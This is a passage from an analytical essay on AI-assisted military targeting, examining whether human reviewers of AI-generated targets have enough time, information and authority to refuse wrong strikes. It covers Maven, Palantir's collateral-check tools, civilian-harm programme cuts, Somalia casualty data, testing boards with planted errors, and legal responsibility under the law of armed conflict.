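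If the officers' accounts are accurate, premise 4 was false for many of Lavender's junior targets, because the people with the power to refuse used almost none of the time they might have had. The strike totals cannot show whether premise 4 was true for American reviewers in Iran. To tell, we would need published figures on how many targets they approved before the war and how long they spent reviewing the rest.

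### Where the saved time goes

AI can give reviewers more time as well as less. If analysts don't have to move data between eight or nine systems, they can spend that time deciding what the data means. Stanley recalls that before Maven, analysts often watched drone video for sixteen hours a day, looking for tiny anomalies. A rested person who looks at fifty flagged clips will probably judge them better than an exhausted one who has watched all the footage. Supporters of the technology also expect it to reduce the mental burden on commanders, according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*.

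A commander can also use the saved time for more targets. Cukor's percentages allow a rough comparison. Suppose an analyst used to prepare one target in an eight-hour day and spent 3% of it, about 14 minutes, on analysis. If software did all the gathering, the analyst could spend all eight hours analyzing that target. If the headquarters then asked for ten targets a day, each would get 48 minutes, more than three times as much as before. Above about 33 targets a day, each would get less analysis than before the software arrived, and at 50 each would get less than ten minutes.

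Those two workloads resemble claims about Maven. CSIS reports that computer vision increased targeting speed tenfold, and cites an anonymous official's estimate that language models add a further fivefold increase. The combined fiftyfold increase would put an analyst past the break-even point. The figures are too imprecise to establish that this has happened, but they do show that the same software can improve or worsen review, depending on how many extra targets a commander demands from the same staff.

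Commanders have good military reasons to ask for more targets in less time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that AI could greatly shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air attacks, and argue that it could do so while maintaining quality and human judgement. Forces could then respond faster to events and act on fresher intelligence. But over three days, an analyst has some chance to notice that a building has changed hands or that a clinic has opened. A one-day cycle would leave two fewer days to notice such changes, even if every formal check remained.

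Just Security lists higher tempo and scale among the main risks to civilians, though it acknowledges that AI may also reduce civilian harm. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) disputes the common defence that AI is worth using if it makes fewer mistakes than people. People and software produce the results together, so a system's accuracy alone cannot show how well a rushed officer will work with it.

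### When a slow decision costs lives

Delay can also kill people. Suppose an enemy has 60 missile launchers, each of which fires once every four hours until it is destroyed. If a strike cell approves 30 attacks an hour, all the launchers are gone in two hours. The average launcher survives for one hour, and together they fire about 15 missiles. If more careful review reduces the pace to six attacks an hour, destroying the launchers takes ten hours and they fire about 75 missiles. To justify the delay, the extra care would have to prevent more harm than the 60 additional missiles cause.

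Iranian drones and missiles hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in the early days of the war, according to Stanley. Two people familiar with its use told The Washington Post that Maven was reducing Iran's ability to strike back. Striking quickly can also protect civilians near a target, because a launcher that is crossing open desert now may be parked beside a farmhouse in twenty minutes.

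This argument justifies speed much better for some targets than for others. The White House total that Klare reports included about 1,500 air defence targets, which could shoot down aircraft that day, and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. A factory can contribute to the war over weeks or months, but it will stay in the same place and is unlikely to do much more damage if the strike waits a day. A force could strike launchers quickly and hold fixed buildings back for a recheck, which was also an option at Minab. Commanders sometimes want to hit fixed targets at the same time as everything else to keep the advantage of surprise, but when they are planning the opening day of a war, they can check those targets beforehand.

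### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass bills, held a hearing on the problem on 16 September. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was from the Pentagon or Palantir, so members did not hear from the people who could have told them how long American reviewers spend on a target.

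*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, had argued in May that the scale of AI-enabled conflict in Iran would test the limits of protecting civilians. In *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, Feldstein (2026) argued that Iran's own unconventional tactics would also test those limits.

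Human Rights Watch had proposed a more specific standard before the hearing. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted safeguards, including one that keeps the speed and scale of military systems within the cognitive capacities of the people who use them. A moratorium would end the hurried approval of AI-generated targets, but it could also return analysts to slowly gathering data by hand. The limit on speed and scale is easier to reconcile with the benefits of AI, but applying it requires a way to measure people's capacities.

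A fixed minimum review time would be simple to write into law. A five-second minimum, for example, might stop someone from pressing a button by reflex. But it would do little to improve a targeting board's review, since the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name would have met it.

Armed forces could instead measure the limit for each kind of target. In an exercise like Scarlet Dragon, they could add known errors to the list, such as a school still listed as a barracks, and increase the number of targets per hour until reviewers began to miss more of the errors. A cell might safely review 80 radars an hour but only five buildings in a town. The commander would then know how many reviewers to assign before raising the pace, or how many targets to leave for the next day.

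## Whether review stops wrong attacks

Premise 5 is that reviewers can refuse an attack, and sometimes do. Retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell gives an example in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). In 2010, he was flying one of two F-16s escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when fighters in a town fired on the convoy from four directions. The rules allowed the pilots to bomb the buildings in self-defence, but Cantwell could see that no vehicles were exploding, and he expected 500-pound bombs to destroy nearby houses too. The pilots held their fire, and a gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later.

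### What a refusal requires

Cantwell could stop that attack alone because a pilot decides whether to release the bomb. Most members of a board or cell have less power. An American military lawyer can advise against a strike but cannot veto it, while a national representative in a coalition can usually keep their own country's aircraft out of it. An analyst's only formal way to object may be to tell a superior.

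A person with the power to object also needs independent information, such as Cantwell's direct view of the convoy, and protection from pressure. In early 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the military services. He has described military lawyers as "roadblocks", according to ProPublica. There is no public evidence that this made a lawyer keep quiet about a particular target. Still, a captain now has more reason to worry about the consequences of objecting to a strike that a general wants.

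Finally, someone has to record the objection. Commanders are likely to think harder about overruling a lawyer if they must write down why, and investigators can later use the record to find out whether anyone saw the problem. Without records, a force can't count how often its reviewers refuse.

### The Dutch veto at Hawija

Reviewers who have the power to refuse a strike can still approve a harmful one if they have too little information, as happened in the Iraqi town of Hawija. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory where Islamic State made car bombs. The factory held far more explosives than the planners had assumed, and the explosion destroyed much of the surrounding district, where displaced families were living. The coalition had expected no civilian deaths, but estimates of the number killed range from about 70 to at least 85.

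No AI was involved, but the Dutch had the kind of human checkpoint that defenders of AI-assisted targeting rely on. A Dutch "red card holder" in the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar compared each mission proposed for Dutch aircraft with the Netherlands' mandate and rules of engagement, and could refuse it. A refusal would have kept the Dutch aircraft away but left the factory on the coalition's list, so another country could have bombed it.

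A Dutch commission chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported on the strike in January 2025. It concluded that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American intelligence and had too little of its own to judge the risk to civilians. The red card holder could see the coalition's description of the target and its forecast of the damage, but lacked access to much of the intelligence behind them. The officer could therefore check whether the mission as described complied with Dutch rules, but could not properly check whether the description was accurate.

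The officer could have refused because the Dutch knew too little. But if the Netherlands had refused every target its own staff could not verify, it would probably have flown few missions, and its allies would have wondered why it had sent aircraft. An officer with a veto therefore needs a rule for deciding when information is missing. If the rule is to approve unless they know of a reason to refuse, they will approve more attacks when they know less.

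An officer who sees only an AI system's output also needs a rule that lets them refuse for lack of evidence.

### What civilian-harm specialists did

After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon began hiring people to supply some of this missing information. Its August 2022 action plan for the programme, called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, set out 133 actions under 11 objectives. ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on the programme. Some worked at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon, and others joined the staffs of regional commands and special operations forces.

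Before an attack, these specialists studied where civilians lived, how they moved around and which services they depended on. They were also supposed to check and update the no-strike list. After reports of civilian deaths, they helped find out what had gone wrong. A specialist looking at Hawija might have asked where the town's displaced families were sleeping, which someone studying only the factory could easily overlook.

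The plan also addressed the mistaken beliefs that had led to the Kabul strike. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Army reopened a school for red teams and held its first course in August 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command added its own training on cognitive bias to mission rehearsals. Wes Bryant, the former strike controller who worked at the centre, recalled that the command's leader ordered thorough reviews of past strikes that had killed civilians and used the findings to require changes.

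The specialists advised commanders, who could overrule them. Critics of the programme argued that the law of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to act quickly. That could happen if each specialist added another approval. But correcting the no-strike list months before a war does not delay the officer who later uses it.

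The number of deaths the programme prevented is hard to estimate. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effects, but the Pentagon rejected this. The case for the specialists therefore rests mainly on the judgement of people who worked with them and on past failures they might have caught.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Many of the people who worked with the civilian protection specialists were senior commanders. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) describes a poll in early 2025 in which Hegseth offered commanders three options: cut 65% of the programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, the mildest option, and two refused all three. Central Command warned that cutting its specialists would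 bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

The cuts went ahead, and by March 2026 about 90% of the programme was gone, former staff told ProPublica. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an internal report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Central Command's team shrank from ten to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of posts to help with the Iran campaign. Officials told The Intercept that the centre's remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

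Newspapers published Bryant's criticism of the cuts shortly before he lost his job. The Pentagon put him on leave in March 2025, with his security clearance at risk, and he resigned that September. An employer may restrict what its staff tell the press, so this is not the same as punishing someone for objecting to a target. But colleagues who saw what happened to Bryant may have become more cautious about objecting in private too.

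The Pentagon acknowledged that American operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting people killed in its strikes on boats (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). The number of strikes also rose sharply that year, and commanders worked under looser rules, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the 153 the specialists would have saved.

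### The inspector general's findings and the department's reply

The inspector general's report of 13 May 2026 found that by February 2025, before the cuts, the Pentagon had mostly completed more than half of the plan's objectives and partly completed the rest. The problems at that stage were slow hiring and weak direction. For example, the steering committee did not decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024, two years after it first met.

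That month was also the last time the committee met. In February 2025, two senior officials proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. By April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision, but commands had begun to reassign their specialists. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm that was due to open that October. The inspector general now judged all 11 objectives to be at risk.

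Several of the unfinished tasks affect whether reviewers refuse strikes. Commands still needed standard training on cognitive bias and common standards for positive identification. The plan told the Joint Staff to standardise the words that analysts and operators use for levels of certainty, but the inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff had done this adequately. If an analyst uses "likely" to mean a 55% chance and a commander takes it to mean 90%, the commander may approve a strike that the analyst would have stopped.

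The inspector general recommended a plan to comply with two federal laws that require a policy on civilian casualties and a working protection centre. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, refused to write the plan, arguing that the department already complied because it had appointed a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. He also argued that policy should reflect the priorities of current leaders. The Joint Staff said it already shares lessons on strike-cell procedures and bias, and that speeding up this work would reduce its quality. The inspector general found both replies inadequate and left the recommendations open.

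Colby's argument shows at most that the centre still exists, not that nine people can do the work of 40. Congress had also asked for specific tasks, not just an office. At a House hearing, Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

There are some doubts about the report's independence. Just Security notes that President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general after work on the report began in late 2024, and that the successor's past ties to the administration have caused concern. Those ties might soften the report's criticism, and the centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026). The findings are therefore more likely to understate the damage than to exaggerate it.

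Ten Democratic lawmakers followed up in July with a letter, published by Rep. Crow's office (2026). They asked whether Central Command had finished its own civilian-harm regulation before it began bombing Iran. The regulation had been a draft in February 2025. They also pointed out that Colby's review of the centre was six months late. Rose and Allam reported that by late August the Pentagon was considering partially restoring the programme.

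### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

If human review reliably stopped wrong attacks, adding AI should not increase the share of strikes that kill civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines whether that share rose in Somalia, one of the first places where American forces used Maven. It compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, published the study with The Intercept in November 2026.

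Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results. The last row of the table gives deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

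Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that were harmful rose from 1 in 7 (roughly 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (roughly 31 of 153). With so few cases, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

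This does not rule out a role for Maven, whose purpose was to help find more targets faster. If it made some of the extra strikes possible, the victims of those strikes are part of its effect. But American policy had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Strikes also needed less vetting by other government agencies, as The Intercept (2019) reported, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve them.

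Strikes began increasing in April 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived. The study's "before" period therefore combines some 15 months under strict rules with eight or nine under loose ones. Comparing the last nine months of 2017 with the following two years would be fairer, because the looser rules applied throughout. But the 2017 period would include few strikes, and the fighting may have changed between the two periods.

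It is also unclear how many of the later strikes used AI. The first troops to receive Maven in Somalia disconnected it, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved it. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that, without that information, drawing firm conclusions about AI's role from a large sample is "nigh impossible".

The casualty counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American strikes have killed at least 91 civilians since 2007, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed evidence, whereas the United States confirms five deaths. The counts for the study's two periods total 104, so they probably include some reports with weaker evidence. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries' forces operate in Somalia, so other countries may have carried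 out some of the strikes attributed to the United States. These problems affect both periods, but not necessarily equally.

The study does not support the claim that early Maven reduced civilian harm, and it cannot show that Maven increased it. Individual cases are more informative about review. For example, a Pentagon inquiry accepted that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child but found that the force had followed its standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). Reviewers who follow every step can still approve a wrong attack if none of the steps would reveal the mistake.

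Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm worker, later told NPR that he was on his way home in the vehicle with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

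If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it. The detection meant that the commander had to make that judgment during a raid. The commander was badly placed to do so, because nobody had been watching the vehicle and there was little surveillance to spare.

### The strikes of February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans in Jordan. That month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent his family a letter of condolence.

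For *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars asked Central Command whether AI had contributed to the mistake. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

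Both statements could be literally true if investigators never looked for signs of AI. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used to choose the target. If that is normal practice, a finding of "no indication" is weak evidence that AI was not involved.

It is also possible that AI correctly found the car and the error was a failure to see a man beside it, or that analysts chose the car without help from AI. To tell these possibilities apart, a force would need to save what the software displayed, who reviewed it and whether anybody objected. Without that record, it cannot learn whether its reviewers are catching the software's mistakes.

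### Evidence that AI reduces civilian harm

Supporters of AI have a good argument that it could help reviewers stop more wrong attacks. Information about civilians is often in photographs, aid workers' reports and social media posts that no analyst has time to go through. Software can search them in minutes. David Deptula, the retired general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such tools are "very, very useful". Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian deaths, also thinks AI could improve militaries' record, though she sees a conflict between acting quickly and checking thoroughly who is near the target.

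The most specific result comes from a prototype AI assistant that the Civilian Protection Center built to answer questions about the civilian environment. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time to produce an assessment by 97%, which would reduce ten hours of work to 18 minutes. The centre also used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands more complete information about civilians. A current defence official told The Intercept that this tool provided a "better layer of protection".

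These signs are promising, but none of them measures harm. An assessment that takes 18 minutes helps civilians if it is accurate and if a commander who would have attacked without one now reads it. It could hurt them if it is wrong but looks complete. The assistant depends on data that people have to collect and check, and the Pentagon was cutting those people and their database while it developed the assistant.

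A better test would compare similar units with and without the tool and count how many wrong targets each approved. No armed force has published such a comparison for real targets. Advocates who say AI has already made targeting more humane and critics who say AI has made it deadlier both lack the evidence to show it.

### What a refusal rate can show

A refusal rate alone does not show how well review works, though a force might offer it as evidence. Suppose two boards each review 1,000 targets and rightly refuse nine, a refusal rate of 0.9%. The first board received only ten wrong targets, because analysts and software had already removed the rest, so it stopped 90% of them and let one through. The second received 100 wrong targets, so it stopped 9% and let 91 through.

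A low refusal rate at the board can also mean that objections succeeded earlier. In American practice, staff try to settle disputes about a target before the board meets. If a lawyer persuades an analyst to withdraw a target at that stage, it does not appear among the board's refusals. A useful count would include targets returned or withdrawn at every stage, with the reasons.

A high refusal rate isn't clearly good either. Reviewers may refuse many targets because the software is poor, or because they are so cautious that they stop lawful attacks. Deptula describes a night early in the Afghan war when restrictive rules led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban's leader, and asks how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that, but wrong refusals do harm that a count of refusals doesn't measure.

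### Planting known errors

Secretly adding 100 wrong targets to the two boards' lists and counting how many each board caught would show a large difference between them. Airports already test staff this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Software engineers use a similar method to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

Suppose the first board catches 90 of the 100 planted errors and the second catches nine. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, each board also catches the same share of the real ones. Dividing the real errors caught by that share gives the total:

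- First board: 9 ÷ 0.90 = 10 real errors, so it missed about one.
- Second board: 9 ÷ 0.09 = 100 real errors, so it missed about 91.

The hard part is making the planted errors realistic. If they are all misspelt names and impossible coordinates, a board that reads carefully will catch them and still approve an attack on a school recorded as a barracks. Some of the errors should therefore be ones that a reviewer can find only by requesting a new image or calling someone who knows the area. If a board misses all of these but catches the rest, it needs better information more than it needs more attentive members.

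The test also needs enough errors. A board that normally catches three-quarters of them would catch all ten in a ten-error test about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so a perfect score on ten proves little. Testers could spread 100 errors over several weeks, which would also keep reviewers from guessing when they were being tested.

Nobody should be able to attack a planted target by accident. A small group outside the board could hold the list of planted errors, and the software that sends out orders could block every target on it. A commander might still reasonably refuse to run the test during a war. It is better to run it during the review of target lists before a war, because no aircraft are waiting and the lists are long. Strike cells could take the test in exercises, with recorded video.

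Forces can also estimate how often a board approves wrong targets by rechecking some of those it has approved. If a separate team with new images rechecked a random 100 of 1,000 approved targets and found three wrong, the whole list would probably contain about 30 mistakes. The force could then remove the three and decide whether to recheck the other 900. Testers could measure how much the AI influences reviewers by showing some of them its recommendation and giving others only the evidence.

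Someone outside the chain of command should see the results, because a commander has little incentive to publish a score of nine out of 100. The Pentagon's inspector general is one candidate. Its office began evaluating the targeting cycle at US Southern Command in May, according to a notice (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026).

### Software that looks for reasons to reject a target

Palantir has built a tool called the Collateral Concern Check that helps people find reasons not to attack, which most targeting software isn't designed to do. An operator chooses a distance from the target and a set of databases, and the tool searches those databases for schools, hospitals, homes and similar places within that distance. It always searches the no-strike list, but because that list can be out of date, users can add other sources, such as phone locations or recent photographs from aid groups.

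A related Palantir program uses AI to look for people who are temporarily in an area, such as families sheltering in a warehouse. The user confirms or rejects each detection, and later checks include the confirmed ones. A search like this might have found the displaced families at Hawija, but only if someone had recorded their presence and an operator had included that source.

The results of the check depend heavily on how far the operator searches and when. A clinic 60 metres from a suspected command post will appear if the operator searches within 100 metres but not within 50. In a crowded city, a wide search will produce warnings for almost every target, and staff may learn to dismiss them all. A commander in a hurry could also run the check only once, early in the process, even though it can be repeated just before the attack.

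A program like this could still help reviewers use their time much better. Suppose a board has 24 hours to review 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and the software flags 45 of the wrong ones and 190 of the others. Although four out of five flags are false alarms, the board can spend 20 seconds on each of the 765 unflagged targets and about five minutes on each of the 235 flagged ones, instead of 86 seconds on every target. However, the five wrong targets that the software missed then get only 20 seconds each, from reviewers who have just seen that it didn't flag them.

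Automation bias would do the most harm in that last group. One remedy is for reviewers to count a software warning as a reason to refuse an attack, but never count the absence of a warning as a reason to approve one. Another is to have a named person resolve each warning in writing before an attack can go ahead, which would also create the record investigators lacked after the strikes of February 2024.

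The public account of these tools comes from Palantir's engineers and a demonstration, so it describes what the tools are meant to do but not how often they succeed. A force could also test them with planted errors. It could leave a known shelter off the no-strike list, keep evidence of it in an aid group's photographs, and see whether the software finds the shelter and whether anyone stops the attack.

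Deptula thinks such checks would be of little use in a war with China, where there would be thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians. That is probably right for an invasion fleet at sea. A defence official who spoke to the magazine thought the checks would still be useful in the war as a whole, because speed raises the risk to civilians and jamming could send weapons off course. Ports, bridges and headquarters in cities would still have civilians nearby, and with so many targets to review, the software might provide the only check for them.

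## Legal judgement and responsibility for a collective decision

A reviewer who approves a mistaken attack has not necessarily broken the law. The law of armed conflict allows for honest mistakes and judges people by the care they took and what they could have known at the time. When AI supplies much of a reviewer's information, lawyers have to work out how far the reviewer may rely on it and who is responsible for a mistake to which the software, the board and the commander all contributed.

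### What counts as feasible

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an ..." to do everything feasible to verify the target. This wording covers the staff who prepare a target as well as the commander who approves it. They must also take "constant care" to spare civilians.

When Britain ratified the protocol, it said that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Orenstein (2026), a retired US Army lawyer, agrees in the legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* that the standard depends on the time and resources available, but holds that it requires at least reasonably current data. A headquarters planning to bomb a building next week can usually meet that requirement by getting a new satellite image.

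Feasibility also depends on rank. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites commentators who argue that a precaution can be beyond a junior commander's authority but feasible for a senior one. An officer with 20 seconds for each name can check very little, but whoever set that pace could have assigned more people. So the force as a whole could fail to take feasible precautions even if every reviewer did everything feasible for them.

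AI may also make more precautions feasible. If a program can compare thousands of target entries with public maps overnight, a commander who has it will find it hard to argue that the comparison was impracticable.

Israel, like the United States, is outside the protocol but accepts that customary law requires precautions in attack. States can still disagree about what the duty involves. Kumar reports that Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands read it as requiring accurate advance intelligence on where protected places are and how civilians live around them. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, people are to distinguish lawful targets in good faith based on the information they have, and mistakes and accidents do not by themselves violate the duty.

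A commander who honestly relied on an old file therefore has a better defence under the American reading. But even under that reading, Orenstein explains, the belief must also be reasonable.

### The reasonable commander

Courts judge proportionality in a similar way. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected. This test protects a commander from hindsight, because the number of people who actually died does not decide the matter, but it does not protect a commander who ignored a warning.

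A commander can formally pass this test because of an earlier mistake. Orenstein points out that an officer who believed the school in Minab was an unoccupied military facility could have expected almost no civilian deaths.

A doubtful label has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose software gives a 90% chance that a building is a command post, and that this figure is accurate. Twenty people work inside, and the collateral damage estimate predicts four deaths in the houses around it. That estimate assumes the label is right. If the label is wrong, the people inside are probably civilians too. If they are, and the bomb would kill all of them, the expected number of civilian deaths is 4 + (0.1 × 20) = 6, which is 50% more than the estimate. The law does not require this calculation, but a reasonable commander would want to know that the estimate of four deaths depends on the label.

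### A score of 0.9 without its basis

Suppose a reviewer sees only the words "command post" and a score of 0.9. The score could mean that nine out of ten buildings with that score are command posts. It could also come from a test in which the software flagged 90% of the command posts and left 90% of the other buildings unflagged.

In a town where ten of the 1,000 buildings are command posts, software with that test result would flag nine command posts and 99 other buildings, so only about 8% of the flagged buildings would be command posts. The same 0.9 could therefore mean that a building is very likely a command post or very likely not one. A reviewer who doesn't know which it means has no reasonable basis for an attack.

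The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, sets out what relying on such software requires in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, its observations on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use AI, but notes that they must still assess information from all available sources. It considers relying solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a military objective unlikely to satisfy the law. Users must be able to understand and challenge the output, which could mean checking it against another source, and they need time to deliberate. These conditions are close to premises 2 and 4 of the argument that AI remains a tool.

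Officers can understand a system in this sense without knowing how a neural network calculates, just as they rely on radar without being able to build one. For the score of 0.9, they would need to know what it measures, how often it has been wrong in similar conditions, which sources it draws on, and how old those sources are. Age matters because even a well-tested program can use a ten-year-old entry.

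Even this may not be enough to judge a particular target. Holland Michel warns that when a system merges several steps of analysis into a single output, users may be left to judge only whether to trust it. An officer who knows that a tenth of the scores are wrong can decide whether the software is useful in general, but cannot tell whether the score for a particular building is one of the wrong ones.

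### Whether existing law is enough

One view is that existing law already deals with this, provided commanders understand their tools. Article 57 mentions no technology, and a commander who attacks because of an unexplained score breaks the same duty as one who attacks because of a rumour from an unknown informant. On this view, armed forces need better training and testing, but no new rules. In a related argument, the law professor Rebecca Crootof writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the US military has the means to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment.

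On this view, the reviewer should ask for the basis of the score. If nobody can supply it, the score can justify a closer look at the building, but not an attack.

Other lawyers doubt that people can exercise the judgement the law assigns to them once AI has shaped what they see. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine Israel's reported use of such systems in Gaza. They argue that the software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, which could limit people's role in legally significant decisions or even exclude them. Opinio Juris similarly argues, about Minab, that AI can amplify and institutionalise existing failures. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions whether investigators can separate "human error" from the systems that shaped how people processed the intelligence.

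The score therefore affected the reviewer before they began to consider it. It may have determined which file they opened and how long they spent on it. Advice to understand the tool comes too late to undo this effect.

The first view is right about what the law prohibits, and the law makes no exception for a commander who trusts a score. But the second explains why even conscientious officers may fail to comply. If a force cannot tell its reviewers what a score is based on, it has given them a duty they cannot perform, and it should slow down or stop using the score to choose targets. States could also require every recommendation to include its sources, their dates and a tested error rate. People on both sides could accept that rule, though it would not help with targets the software never showed anyone.

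### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the building with the score of 0.9 was actually an agricultural office. Software ranked it, a board recommended striking it, a commander approved the strike, and the bomb killed the clerks inside. Whether someone committed a crime, whether the state owes reparation and whether anyone deserves blame are separate questions.

| Form of responsibility | Who answers | What it depends on |
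|---|---|---|
| War crime | An individual | A serious violation, committed with intent or, on a broader reading, recklessness |
| Dereliction of duty in US military law | A uniformed service member | A duty the person knew or should have known about, and at least a negligent failure to perform it |
| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law by its forces |
| Moral blame | Anyone who contributed | A fault that the person could have avoided |

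Criminal liability is hard to establish for a collective decision because it depends on one person's state of mind. According to Orenstein, the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction, and even gross negligence is not enough. Kumar shows that the Yugoslav tribunal used a broader standard, which counted reckless attacks on civilians as wilful. American military law generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. Under all these standards, a commander who carefully checked the agricultural office and honestly believed it was a command post would not be a war criminal.

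The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows what can happen when the people with knowledge of a target are not the people with authority over the strike. A committee advising the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor concluded in 2000 that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. The committee also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million for the people killed and injured.

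Superiors can be liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. According to Orenstein, a commander must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the Rome Statute also covers military commanders who "should have known". The broader standard makes less difference than it seems to, because a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If a dozen people each made a small, honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

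Orenstein considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge in the American system because it does not require intent to hit civilians. A prosecutor would still have to connect the failure to a particular person. The offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who left an old entry unchanged or an engineer who overstated what a score meant.

State responsibility avoids much of this difficulty because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, whichever officer was at fault. If they broke the law, the state owes full reparation. But if everyone reasonably relied on the person before them in the process, and the software failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the state can argue under the good-faith reading that nobody broke the law. If that argument succeeded, the clerks' families would have no legal right to compensation.

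### Blame for the last human

Moral blame tends to fall on whoever acted last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. In targeting, this would often be the officer who pressed "approve".

That would be unfair to an officer who had 86 seconds and no access to the evidence. It would also protect the people who bought the software, wrote its labels or demanded 1,000 targets a day. Crootof notes that the US government shields military contractors from product liability, so the harm from defects falls on taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians.

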